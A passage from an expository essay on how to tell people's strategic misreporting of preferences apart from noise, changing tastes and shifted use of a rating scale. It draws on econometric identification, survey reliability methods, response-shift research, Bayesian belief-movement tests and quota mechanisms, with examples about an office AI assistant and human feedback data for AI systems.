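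Magnac and Thesmar find that knowing when the process ends doesn't solve the problem by itself, even though a forward-looking person has no future to protect in the last round. If our viewer suddenly likes cat videos in that round, she may have stopped protecting her feed or started to enjoy the videos. To choose between these explanations, we have to assume that her taste stayed the same, which is another exclusion restriction.

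The problem gets worse if the data mix different types of people whom the researcher can't tell apart. Magnac and Thesmar find that with two hidden types, we could assume almost any behaviour for one, within limits, and still choose behaviour for the other so that the two together fit the overall data.

Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) write in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that most researchers choose a discount factor in advance, usually between 0.9 and 0.99 a year. They note that several recent studies that estimated it found values below 0.9, so people and firms may be less patient than researchers tend to assume. If our viewer's discount factor *β* is 0.5 and we set it to 0.9, we estimate her taste for pressing "like" at 2.6 when it is 1.

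Hao and colleagues suggest the less arbitrary approach of restricting the shape of people's payoffs. A researcher might assume, for example, that more of something good is never worse, or that each additional unit adds less than the one before. The researcher can then discard the discount factors that would imply payoffs that break these assumptions. Combined with the earlier results, this can leave only a few possible values, or just one.

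### Stable tastes with changed knowledge or habits

The difficulty so far has been that changing tastes can explain anything. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker take the opposite extreme, proposing that economists treat tastes as stable and look for other causes of changed behaviour. For example, someone who listens to more classical music every year need not have acquired a new taste. In their account, she has become better at appreciating music, so an hour of listening now gives her more of something she always wanted. Economists call the knowledge and habits she has built up *consumption capital*.

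Stigler and Becker's description can also apply to Maria, who rated her wish for detail in meeting summaries at 50 in January and 80 in June. She has always wanted to know what happened in the meetings. After months of practice, she finds her way around a long summary quickly, so the extra detail is now worth her time. Her underlying preference for detail has still changed, but the description attributes that change to practice and treats her more basic wish as constant.

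Gene Callahan, writing in Mises Daily, objected that Stigler and Becker define changes in taste out of existence. If someone liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, he argued, most people would say that her tastes have changed. The objection is fair when nobody can measure the change in knowledge or habit, since a researcher can always invent a hidden factor and declare tastes stable. But if the factor is measurable, the two descriptions can lead to different predictions. If practice explains Maria's 80, then colleagues who have read as many summaries should show a similar change, and hers should partly reverse after a long break. If her new role as team lead explains it, a break from summaries should make little difference.

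### Assumptions that break the tie

To choose between explanations, we have to rule some out with information that the reports don't contain. There are four common ways to do this, and we use Ines's 10 and 8 to show what each can achieve.

We could assume a limit on how fast tastes change. Suppose Ines's ideal moves by at most half a point between rounds, and she reports it honestly with an error of at most one point. Her ideal was then at least 9 in round one and at most 9 in round two, so it is now between 8.5 and 9. This is *partial identification*, where the data and assumptions narrow the answer to a range rather than a single value. Here the range misses her true ideal of 7 because the assumption of honesty is false. A researcher who also allowed for strategy would need to assume a limit on how far Ines would misreport, or the range would become much wider.

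We could also assume a known response rule. If we know that Ines always chooses the report that brings the current setting closest to her ideal, and that she correctly predicts her colleagues' answers, then her 8 in round two means that she wanted exactly 7. Her 10 in round one is less informative because 10 is the top of the scale, and she would have reported it for any ideal of 6.8 or more. She could therefore have wanted 9 in round one and 7 in round two, so we can't conclude that her taste stayed the same, even if we are certain that she is strategic.

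We could also look for a factor that changes only the incentive. Suppose Ines knows that her colleagues' average is about to drop to 6. If the system will use the third-round answers, a strategic Ines reports 10. If it announces that it won't use them, she reports 7. The other three explanations predict the same report in both cases, apart from random error, as long as the announcement doesn't affect her taste, her care in answering or the number she sees beforehand.

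Finally, evidence of the preference may come from outside the reports. For example, Ines may have the same feature on her computer at home, where nobody else affects the setting, and keep it at 7. This suggests her reports at work are strategic, but only if she wants the same thing in both places.

The data can sometimes show that such an assumption is wrong. Abbring and Daljord find that exclusion restrictions rule out some patterns of choice. In the cat-video example, suppose that a like had been worth two points more to the viewer than no like when it lowered the value of her later recommendations by only two points. The same subtraction would then give a *β* of 1.5, which would mean that she cares more about the next recommendations than about the present. If we don't believe that, we have to give up an assumption, such as that her taste for the video was the same in both situations.

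## How is real change separated from noise and from a changed use of the scale?

People's answers change even when they have nothing to gain by misreporting, so any test for strategic misreporting has to allow for this. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues gives an idea of how much. Its patients were hypothetical, so participants couldn't help a patient they favoured get a kidney by answering falsely.

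In each session, participants made 60 choices between two patients described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, dependent children and past violent crimes. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were, on average, about 45 hours apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions in a new random order each time to make them harder to recognise. Someone who completed three sessions therefore answered each one six times.

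Keswani and colleagues define *response stability* as the share of these answers that match the participant's more frequent choice. On average, participants departed from their more frequent choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who answered by coin toss would depart from theirs about 34% of the time over six repeats.

Answers changed least when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and more when the features were evenly divided. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are more than random noise, because they depend on how difficult a participant found the comparison, how many features the participant used and, to a lesser extent, how long they took. But random error would also produce the link with difficulty, because a small lapse of attention is enough to reverse a choice between two patients who seem almost equally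 deserving.

A second measure, *model stability*, looks for changes in how a participant decides. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the participant's choices from the eight features. They then applied the models from two sessions to the same 10,000 random comparisons and measured how often the predictions agreed beyond chance. Models from sessions further apart in time tended to agree less. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but it is some evidence of changes that accumulate, because random error alone gives no reason for sessions a week apart to differ more than sessions two days apart.

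Splitting the participants at the median of each measure gives four groups:

| Repeated answers | Decision model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features at first and on fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on more features at first and on fewer later |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many features throughout, with little change |
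| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on many features throughout, but changed their relative importance a lot |

The people in the last row may have kept revising their priorities, or they may just have answered more randomly. A model fitted to 60 erratic choices will give the features different weights each time, even if the person's priorities stay the same. The people in the last row also answered faster than those in the third row, which suggests they deliberated less. The two measures are also strongly correlated (0.65), as we would expect if random error lowers both.

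Instability made people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of a participant's choices and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the last row than for those in the first. The gap was only 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on all participants' choices together, but this model made more errors in every group. In three of four tests, networks trained on a single session from a person in the last row also became less accurate as that person made further choices. This points to real change, because a person who is only erratic should be as hard to predict tomorrow as next week, but growing carelessness could have the same effect.

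### Noise that does not cancel out

Ghafouri and colleagues found that developers may not be able to average away errors in judgements of harm by asking more people, as they could if the errors were random and had no direction. They used a public dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical phrasing.

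Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings averaging 13.2 points higher than the others'. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because a filter for consistency may favour people who use the top of the scale. Someone who rates almost everything 95, for example, is very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a model trained on the ratings.

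They also examined 44 cases from another dataset in which a person had rated an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed an opinion on the spot in 14. For example, one rater gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

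*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that little can be learned from showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they still agree. In its experiment, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. After four of these choices, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why they chose it. Participants didn't object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which confused Lucifer with the planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

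This is called *choice blindness*, but it doesn't mean the participants had no preferences. In 69 of the 200 cases, their explanation fitted the answer they had chosen, even though they hadn't reported a swap. In 42 cases it fitted the substituted answer, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Some participants described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end, so they may have noticed more than they said at the time. Wu also didn't repeat the comparisons, so we don't know how many people would have made the same choice again. Still, if an office assistant wrongly told Maria that she had asked for very short summaries in January, she might well explain why she had wanted them. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, swapped choices between faces carried over into people's later choices, so the assistant's mistake could also affect Maria's later answers.

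Errors on close comparisons, where Keswani and colleagues found the most instability, can be especially harmful in training. Wu trained reward models, which learn from people's choices to score AI answers, on data with 30% of the choices reversed. The models learned almost nothing when the closest comparisons were reversed, but still learned most of what they could when the clearest ones were.

### What a third round adds

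With only two rounds of reports, a low correlation between them could come from real change or from random error. In 1969, the sociologist David Heise proposed separating the two by asking the same people the same question three times. This works because random error makes any two rounds differ, however close together, while real change accumulates over time.

The method estimates two quantities. *Reliability* is the share of the differences between people's reports that reflects real differences, with the rest due to error. *Stability* is the correlation between people's true answers in two rounds. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) sets out the algebra. Let *r12* be the correlation between the reports in rounds one and two, and *s12* the stability between the same rounds. If reliability is the same in every round, then

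*r12 = reliability × s12*

*r23 = reliability × s23*

*r13 = reliability × s12 × s23*

Error lowers each correlation once, but *r13* contains two rounds' worth of real change. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

*reliability = r12 · r23 / r13*

Dividing *r13* by this gives the stability from round one to round three:

*s13 = r13² / (r12 · r23)*

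Suppose a company asks 500 employees three times how much detail they want in their meeting summaries. Their answers correlate at 0.6 between consecutive rounds and 0.5 between the first and third. Reliability is then 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72, and stability is 0.25 / 0.36 = 0.69. People's real wishes changed less than their reports did, because 28% of the variation in each round's reports was error.

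With the two neighbouring correlations held fixed, the third correlation determines how much of the apparent change is attributed to error. If it were also 0.6, reliability would be 0.6 and stability would be 1, so all the apparent change would be error. If it were 0.36, reliability would be 1 and all the change would be real.

These figures describe the 500 employees as a group and can't be used to determine whether any one of them changed her mind. They also don't reflect a change that everybody shares. If all 500 add ten points to their answers in June, the correlations stay the same.

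Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied the method to 265 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was 0.92 for facts, 0.66 for attitudes and 0.49 for beliefs about race. Stability should be 1 for facts that can't change, such as a person's zodiac sign. It was close to 1 for the fixed demographic and religious facts, which is some evidence that the method works.

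The method can also give impossible results. Reliability can't exceed 1, but the estimates were about 1.1 for five items and 10.0 for another. Hout and Hastings attribute the five estimates of about 1.1 to sampling error. Because the method divides one correlation by another, small differences in the correlations can change the result considerably. In the company example, a third correlation of 0.45 would have given a reliability of 0.80, and one of 0.55 would have given 0.65.

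The method assumes that the next true answer depends only on the current one, not on earlier ones. Hout and Hastings suspect that this was wrong for employment during the recession. Someone who had a job in 2006 and lost it by 2008 was probably more likely to be working again in 2010 than someone who was out of work in both earlier years. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor departures from this assumption can greatly bias the estimated reliability, and that sampling error can be very large when stability is low.

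The method also assumes that errors in different rounds are unrelated. If people remember a careless first answer and repeat it, the error will look like a real preference. Being interviewed can also change later answers. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found this effect in at least some of the survey's questions. Part of this change may be value learning, which calls for a different kind of model.

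### When a temporary change counts as error

Even a model that fits the data well can misclassify real change as noise. In *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976) used a large citation index to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. A four-round version of Heise's model fitted the counts very well and gave a reliability of about 0.64. At that reliability, errors in the index would account for more than a third of the variation between chemists, which seemed far too much for a list of publications.

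So they recounted one year's articles using a different index and tried several models on both sets of counts. In the most plausible model, the reliability of the counts was about 0.94. A chemist's general tendency to publish changes slowly, but the number of articles in a given year also depends on circumstances that don't carry over to the next. The original model had treated this temporary variation as counting error. Its 0.64 was a reasonable estimate of how well one year's count reflects a chemist's tendency to publish, but not of how accurately the index counts articles.

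The extra data didn't fully settle the matter, because a rival model in which the two indexes' errors were strongly correlated fitted exactly as well. Hargens and colleagues rejected that model because they couldn't think why two separate organisations would make the same errors.

The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose Maria needs very detailed summaries during an audit in June and then returns to her usual preference. Her June report is accurate, but the three-round method would count the temporary difference as error. A system can ignore that difference when estimating her usual preference, but should account for it when writing her summaries in June.

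It therefore matters how often changes last. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey used 183 attitudes and behaviours from the General Social Survey to test whether people actively update their views as they learn or have dispositions that settle early in life and stay much the same. The results were mixed but fitted the settled-dispositions account better. If this also holds for feedback to an AI system, many changes between rounds will be temporary.

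### Detecting a changed scale

None of these methods is designed to detect a change in how a person uses the scale. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can rate answers very consistently without rating what the developer intended. If everyone's standards shift in the same way between rounds, the correlations won't show it.

Health researchers study changes in how people use a scale under the name "response shift". Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, describe it as part of how patients adapt to a serious illness. It can also occur during recovery. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* gives the example of a patient who says she feels guilty "most of the time" both at diagnosis and after six months of treatment, but means a different level of guilt each time.

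A method that Frans Oort proposed in 2005 looks for such shifts by comparing several questions about the same thing. It assumes that the average answer to each question has the form

*average answer = intercept + loading × average underlying level*

A question's *loading* is how strongly its answers respond to the underlying level, here depression, and its *intercept* is what the average answer would be if that level were zero. A researcher first fits a model in which each question has the same intercept and loading before and after treatment. If this fits poorly, the researcher lets them differ for one question at a time to find which one has changed. The researcher compares the underlying levels only after these checks. Statisticians call it *measurement invariance* when the questions work the same way on both occasions.

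Suppose patients rate their problems with sleep, concentration and guilt from 0 to 10, and the ratings average 6 for each before treatment. Afterwards they average 4 for sleep and concentration but 5.5 for guilt, so the raw ratings improve by an average of 1.5 points. If each loading is 1, Oort's method would typically put the true improvement at 2 points and attribute the high rating for guilt to a shift of 1.5 points in that question's intercept. In this interpretation, the patients now apply a stricter standard to guilt, which hides part of their recovery.

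*Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* explains how to distinguish the three kinds of response shift. A change in an intercept indicates recalibration of people's standards, and a change in a loading's value indicates reprioritization. A question that starts or stops being related to the underlying level indicates reconceptualization.

*Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial with 155 patients in which recalibration made them seem more depressed after treatment than they were. The shift was larger after psychotherapy than after medication, so comparing raw scores would have understated the benefit of psychotherapy relative to medication. But a study of 320 adolescents found a shift in the opposite direction, so we can't apply one standard correction to everyone's scores.

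The labels depend on assumptions that are hard to check. In the example, guilt may really have improved less than sleep and concentration. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* points out that the method assumes most people shift in the same direction and only a minority of the questions are affected. If the patients had become stricter by 1.5 points on all three questions, the averages would all be 5.5, and the method would find no response shift and an improvement of only half a point. The same paper warns that some forms of recalibration can look like reprioritization, and vice versa.

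An AI system that asks a single question can't use this method, because one rating can't show whether Maria's standard or her wish has changed. The developer could ask several questions or use a fixed example, which health researchers call a *vignette*. In January and again in June, the assistant would show Maria the same sample summary and ask her where it belongs on the scale. If she says 50 in January and 80 in June, her use of the scale has changed, and her request for 80 may be the same wish as her earlier request for 50. This works only if she judges the sample the way she judges her own summaries. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* adds that ratings of a vignette can change for irrelevant reasons if it describes something outside a person's experience, as a sample summary might for someone who has never used the assistant.

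### How steady exaggeration passes the tests

Repeating a question reveals errors that vary from round to round, but a person can give the same false answer every time. Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, criticise definitions of reliability that equate it with consistency, because these assume random error and overlook repeated false answers. Among the reasons for a false answer, they list lying to hide an unpopular attitude. They propose a simple formula for reports that contain both kinds of error:

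*report = c + (1 + d) × true answer + random error*

Here *c* raises or lowers everyone's report by the same amount, and *d* stretches or shrinks the differences between people.

Strategic exaggeration can take this form. Suppose the company pairs its employees, and each pair shares an assistant that averages their two answers. Everyone expects their partner to report 50. To make the average equal her ideal, *θ*, an employee has to report 2*θ* − 50, so someone who wants 60 reports 70. In Smith and Stephenson's formula, *c* is −50 and *d* is 1.

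Suppose honest reports would have had a reliability of 0.72, as before. Out of 100 units of variance (a measure of how much the reports differ), 72 would come from real differences between people and 28 from random error. Exaggeration doubles everyone's distance from 50, which multiplies the real part by four, to 288. The random part stays at 28 because people's hands slip on the slider just as much. The three-round method then gives a reliability of 288/316, or 0.91, and the estimated stability is still 0.69. Exaggeration therefore makes the reports look more trustworthy, as long as nobody reaches the end of the scale.

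A filter for inconsistent raters similarly misses consistent exaggeration, since someone who answers 100 every time will always pass. How a researcher interprets exaggeration therefore depends largely on how long it lasts. If it is limited to one round, it looks like noise. If it begins in the second round and continues, it looks like a change of preference, and if it was there from the start, it looks like the preference itself. Other features of the sequence may still reveal it, such as how a person answers when they know no more rounds will follow.

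Asking several questions helps only in some cases. If Maria knows that only the slider affects her summaries and starts to exaggerate on it in June, her answers to the other questions will stay the same. Oort's method would then find a shift in the slider's intercept, although a researcher would probably call it recalibration. If she was already exaggerating in January, the intercept is the same in both rounds and the method finds no shift. If she believes that all the questions affect her summaries, she has a reason to exaggerate on all of them. Hargens and colleagues could check one index against another because two separate organisations had compiled them, but here Maria gives all the answers herself.

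## Can the sequence of reports give strategy away?

Someone who exaggerates steadily can pass the usual tests for noise, but her reports may still follow a pattern that an honest person's would not. To find it, a researcher first has to describe how honest reports behave. That description is the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that a test tries to reject. Besides honesty, it always has to specify how an honest person learns, how often her wishes change or how carefully she answers.

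### Revisions that past reports predict

Suppose an office tries out detailed meeting summaries for a few weeks. Each week the assistant asks Maria how likely she is to keep them when the trial ends. The higher her answer, the more detail she gets in the meantime. If she says 70% but already expects to say 60% next week, she should say 60% now. If Maria answers honestly and is a *Bayesian*, someone who weighs all her evidence correctly, her expected revision is always zero, whatever she has answered before. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*. A rise can still be more likely than a fall, as long as the possible fall is correspondingly larger.

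In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) use this property to build a test that requires no knowledge of what the person has seen. They square each change in a person's belief and add up the squares to get its *movement*. They measure *uncertainty* as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current belief. This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, and zero when the person is certain either way. For a single revision from *p* to *p′*, a little algebra gives

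*movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − p′)*

A Bayesian's next belief equals her current one on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Her expected movement therefore equals her expected fall in uncertainty.

If Maria starts at 0.5 and ends up certain, her uncertainty falls by 0.25, so her expected movement must also be 0.25. If she learns everything at once, she jumps from 0.5 to 0 or 1, and either jump has a movement of 0.25. She might instead learn in two steps, going first to 0.75 or 0.25 and then to certainty. From 0.75, she should end at 1 three times out of four, with a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. The other one time in four, she falls to 0, and the total is 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625. The average is ¾ × 0.125 + ¼ × 0.625 = 0.25. It is the same if she goes to 0.25 first.

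Early exaggeration can break this equality. Suppose Maria believes 70% throughout, but says 90% in the first week to get plenty of detail, then returns to 70%. Her movement is 0.04, but her apparent uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.21, so her movement minus her reduction in uncertainty is 0.16. Understating has the opposite effect. If a colleague hides her enthusiasm by saying 60% and admits to 90% only in the last week, the difference is −0.06. One such revision proves nothing, but a researcher can average the differences over many people and test whether the result is zero.

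The test can't detect exaggeration in a step that starts at 50%, because 2*p* − 1 is zero there. If everyone honestly said 50% and then jumped to an exaggerated 80%, the difference would be zero for that step. Checking whether the average revision is zero would catch this.

Rejecting the null hypothesis for one person takes a lot of movement. If Maria starts at 50% and the trial ends in certainty, Augenblick and Rabin can reject it at the 5% level once her movement exceeds 2.69. A swing from 0 to 100% adds only 1, so she would have to reverse herself completely almost three times. Their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. Too little movement by one person isn't grounds for rejecting the null hypothesis, since a Bayesian may become certain in many tiny steps.

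Ordinary ratings are harder to test than probabilities. Suppose Maria is still learning how much detail she likes, and her rating is her best guess at the level she will settle on. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without further information, any sequence of such guesses could be very likely for some Bayesian, so the researcher needs to know how uncertain Maria was at the start, or at least the limits of the scale. On a slider from 0 to 100, a Bayesian who starts at 50 has an expected movement of at most 50 × 50 = 2,500. Maria's change from 50 to 80 has a movement of 30 × 30 = 900, which gives no reason for suspicion.

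Honest people also fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty would justify. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal trait. Random reporting error also adds movement, but in their simulation errors of up to about ten percentage points either way added only 8%. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found a much larger excess. Movement in Americans' wage expectations was 518% of the fall in uncertainty, and their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this. The respondents also had no obvious reason to lie about the wages they expected.

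A more likely reason is that people overreact to new information or forget what they knew before, both of which produce excess movement in Augenblick and Rabin's model. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) report in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. One more meeting summary is weak evidence about whether Maria will want to keep them, so she might overreact to it. Even an algorithm that predicts baseball results failed Augenblick and Rabin's test slightly, with too little movement, so failing the test doesn't by itself show strategic misreporting.

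Drifting taste can also make honest reports fail the test. The test assumes that a person is learning about something fixed, but what Maria wants may change from week to week. If her taste rises during busy weeks and then returns to its usual level, a high rating predicts a fall. If her taste keeps changing without settling, her ratings keep moving without her becoming more certain.

A careful strategist can pass the test by keeping her false answers coherent. Maria could pretend that she started the trial at 70% instead of 50%, then revise her answer as someone who really started there would. Augenblick and Rabin note that their test accepts beliefs that would be correct for someone who had seen different evidence. Recording the final outcome can expose some of these cases. If people say 80% every week but only half of them keep the summaries, the last jump, to 0% or 100%, has an average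 movement of 0.34, while uncertainty falls by only 0.16. But when a person only rates her own taste, there may be no final outcome to record.

### A limited supply of strong answers

A system can also limit how often a person may give each answer. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, give the example of two people who make many separate choices between options *a* and *b*. On each choice, a person prefers one of the options either weakly, by one point, or strongly, by two. The four possibilities are equally likely. The system should pick the option with more points and toss a coin if they tie. With only one choice, both people would claim a strong preference even if theirs was weak. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore require each person to use each of the four answers on exactly a quarter of the choices.

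Suppose Maria and her colleague Tom face such a quota, and Maria prefers *b* strongly on one choice, where getting it is worth 2 points to her, and weakly on another, where it is worth 1. She could swap her two answers, but she doesn't know which of four equally likely answers Tom will give. A strong answer gets her *b* with probability 7/8 and a weak one with probability 5/8. If she is honest, she can expect 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8 = 2.375 points. If she swaps her answers, she can expect 2 × 5/8 + 1 × 7/8 = 2.125. Swapping lowers her expected score because to exaggerate her weak preference, she must give a weak answer on the choice that matters more to her.

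The quota may still force her to lie, because the share of choices she feels strongly about may not be exactly half. But over many choices, her real preferences will come close to the expected frequencies. Jackson and Sonnenschein calculate that the share of forced lies shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of choices, so having a hundred times as many choices cuts it to about a tenth.

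Tom can't harm Maria much by lying either. His answers have to meet the same quota, so she faces about the same mix of support and opposition as she would if he were honest. By being as honest as the quota allows, she can secure almost the result the system was designed to give her, and so can Tom. That result is efficient, meaning that neither could do better on average without the other doing worse. Since both can secure nearly that result, neither can gain much by lying.

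The choices can also be spread over time. A person who has used up her strong answers then has none left for the remaining rounds. The result still holds if there are enough rounds and people care enough about the later ones.

A system could also let people answer freely and check the frequencies afterwards. The null hypothesis is that the person answers honestly and her preferences follow the known distribution. Suppose Maria is expected to strongly prefer *b* on a quarter of 100 independent choices. If she is honest, she will say so between 17 and 33 times in about 95% of cases. A strategist whose true number is 25 could therefore add eight false claims and pass. Over 10,000 choices, the same test allows only about 85 false claims, less than 1% of the choices.

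A quota can cause more lies than it requires. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in a correction to the original paper, describe a person who must use each of three answers once in three rounds. Suppose the answers are Thai, Greek and Italian lunches, and she wants Thai, Thai and Greek. She could meet the quota with one lie by answering Thai, Italian, Greek. But if she can't stand Italian food on the second day and wouldn't mind it on the third, she will prefer to answer Thai, Greek, Italian, which takes two lies. With three possible answers, she tells at most twice as many lies as the quota requires, so the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

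In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) calculate how many errors a quota causes when the number of decisions is limited or the quota is slightly wrong. If a doctor has to meet a quota for three medications across 200 patients, at most 10% of them are expected to get the wrong one because of the quota. If there are many patients and the quota underestimates the need for one medication by one percentage point, fewer than 2% get the wrong one.

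Small errors in the assumed distribution are therefore tolerable, but a system may know much less about a new user. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) study someone who leaves several decisions to a better-informed agent without knowing anything about how the circumstances behind them are distributed. If she wants the best worst-case guarantee, and preferences are similar enough across decisions, she gains nothing by linking the decisions.

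### Preferences that persist

Swapping her answers lost Maria a quarter of a point because she couldn't predict Tom's. If his preferences persist from week to week, his last answer helps her predict his next one. Suppose Maria weakly prefers *b* in a week when she expects Tom to strongly favour *a*, and strongly prefers *b* in a week when she expects him to strongly favour *b* too. If she answers honestly, she loses the first choice and wins the second, for 2 points. If she swaps her answers, she gets a coin toss on the first and still wins the second, for an expected 2.5 points. She has used each answer as often as before, so she still meets the quota.

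Escobar and Toikka (2013) deal with this problem in *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information*. They assume that preferences or costs follow a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. In their example, two firms report their costs every period, and the firm with the lower reported cost makes the sale. The first firm's cost is low or high, and the second's is medium or very high. Each firm's cost stays the same from one period to the next with a known probability, say 90%. If both are honest, the second firm makes about 25% of the sales. It could instead report a medium cost exactly when the first firm's last report was high. It would then make 45% of the sales while still reporting each cost half the time.

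Escobar and Toikka catch this by grouping the periods according to what both firms reported last time and what the other firm is reporting now. Within each group, the frequencies of a firm's reports have to match the known probabilities. After reporting a medium cost, for example, the second firm should report it again about 90% of the time, whatever the first firm reported. The test allows for chance, but becomes stricter as more cases accumulate. If a firm fails, the system replaces its later reports with random ones that follow the known process.

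The designer can make an honest firm's probability of passing as close to 1 as desired, even if the other firm lies. A dishonest firm can pass only if its reports follow nearly the same pattern as honest ones, so it can't systematically exploit what it knows about its competitor. If it fails, simulated reports replace its own, so it still can't exploit that knowledge. An honest firm therefore gets nearly its intended profit whatever the other does, and over many periods a firm can gain little by lying, for the same reason as under Jackson and Sonnenschein's quota.

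This test also rejects honest people whose preferences change. Suppose Maria used to want detailed summaries in about half of all weeks, but since her promotion she wants them every week. Her reports no longer match the old probabilities, so the system would start replacing them with simulated reports based on those probabilities. A plain quota would make her ask for short summaries half the time even though she no longer wants them.

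Ball and Kattwinkel point out that methods for persistent preferences rely on precise knowledge of the underlying process. If a system learns this process from Maria's own reports and she has exaggerated from the start, its baseline will include the exaggeration. She would then pass the system's test by continuing to exaggerate and fail it if she began reporting honestly.

### Cycles and contradictory answers

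If Maria says she prefers Thai to Greek food, Greek to Italian and Italian to Thai, no ranking can fit all three answers. Checks for such cycles test the null hypothesis that a person has one fixed ranking and reports it without error. A cycle disproves this hypothesis, but error-free reporting was not very plausible to begin with.

Suppose Maria has a fixed ranking and gets each of the three comparisons wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. She produces a cycle either by getting only the comparison between her first and last choices wrong, or by getting only the other two wrong. The combined probability is

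*e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)*

In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, participants departed from their more frequent choice 6% to 20% of the time. At those error rates, an honest person would produce a cycle in about 6% to 16% of such triples. If she were indifferent and tossed a coin each time, she would produce one in 25% of them. In a survey with dozens of triples, most honest people would probably contradict themselves at least once.

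A person's actions can also contradict her stated beliefs. Someone might say that rain is unlikely and then take an umbrella that she'd rather leave at home. In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli (2024) note that participants in experiments choose the best action given their own stated beliefs less often than plausible error rates would suggest, and they test whether uncertainty about those beliefs is responsible. *Elusive Beliefs*, by Wolff and Bauer (2018), models how such uncertainty could produce the inconsistency. A person has a range of possible probabilities in mind but can't inspect the whole range, so each decision rests on one draw from it. She may draw 30% when a researcher asks her and 60% when she has to act, so her two responses conflict even though she never meant to mislead anyone.

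Drifting taste can also produce contradictions if enough time passes between questions. A researcher can reduce this problem by asking the questions close together, and can reduce random error by repeating each one. If a cycle persists through many repetitions within an hour, neither drift nor carelessness explains it well. But the person may be comparing different things in each choice, such as price when she chooses between Thai and Greek and distance when she chooses between Greek and Italian.

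Strategic people contradict themselves when they lie on some questions and not on others, or when a change in what other people want makes a different lie more useful. They can avoid this by choosing a false ranking and sticking to it. The simulated voters of Naamani-Dery and colleagues did so only as far as their earlier answers required. A strategist who writes her false ranking down will produce fewer cycles than an honest person who answers from memory. A system that discards inconsistent users could therefore keep more of the strategists.

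Making any of these tests more sensitive wouldn't help much. Maria may drop from 90% to 70% because she exaggerated in the first week, or because she overreacted to one excellent summary and came back down after a dull one. The revision test gives 0.16 in both cases because the reports are the same. More data of the same kind can make us more certain that the model of honest behaviour is wrong, but we still won't know whether Maria was dishonest, weighed the evidence incorrectly, changed her taste or made errors. To establish strategy, a researcher needs an exclusion restriction, such as a change in incentives that doesn't affect taste.

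## What does changing the incentive to misreport reveal?

A researcher can test for strategy by changing what people's reports achieve, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the reports change. In the earlier example, each pair of employees at a company shares an assistant that averages their two answers about meeting summaries. The company picks half the pairs at random and tells them that this month's answers are only for its records. The other pairs' answers count as usual. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should have similar tastes and use the scale in similar ways. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the researcher can conclude that the message caused the difference, without knowing what any employee really wants.

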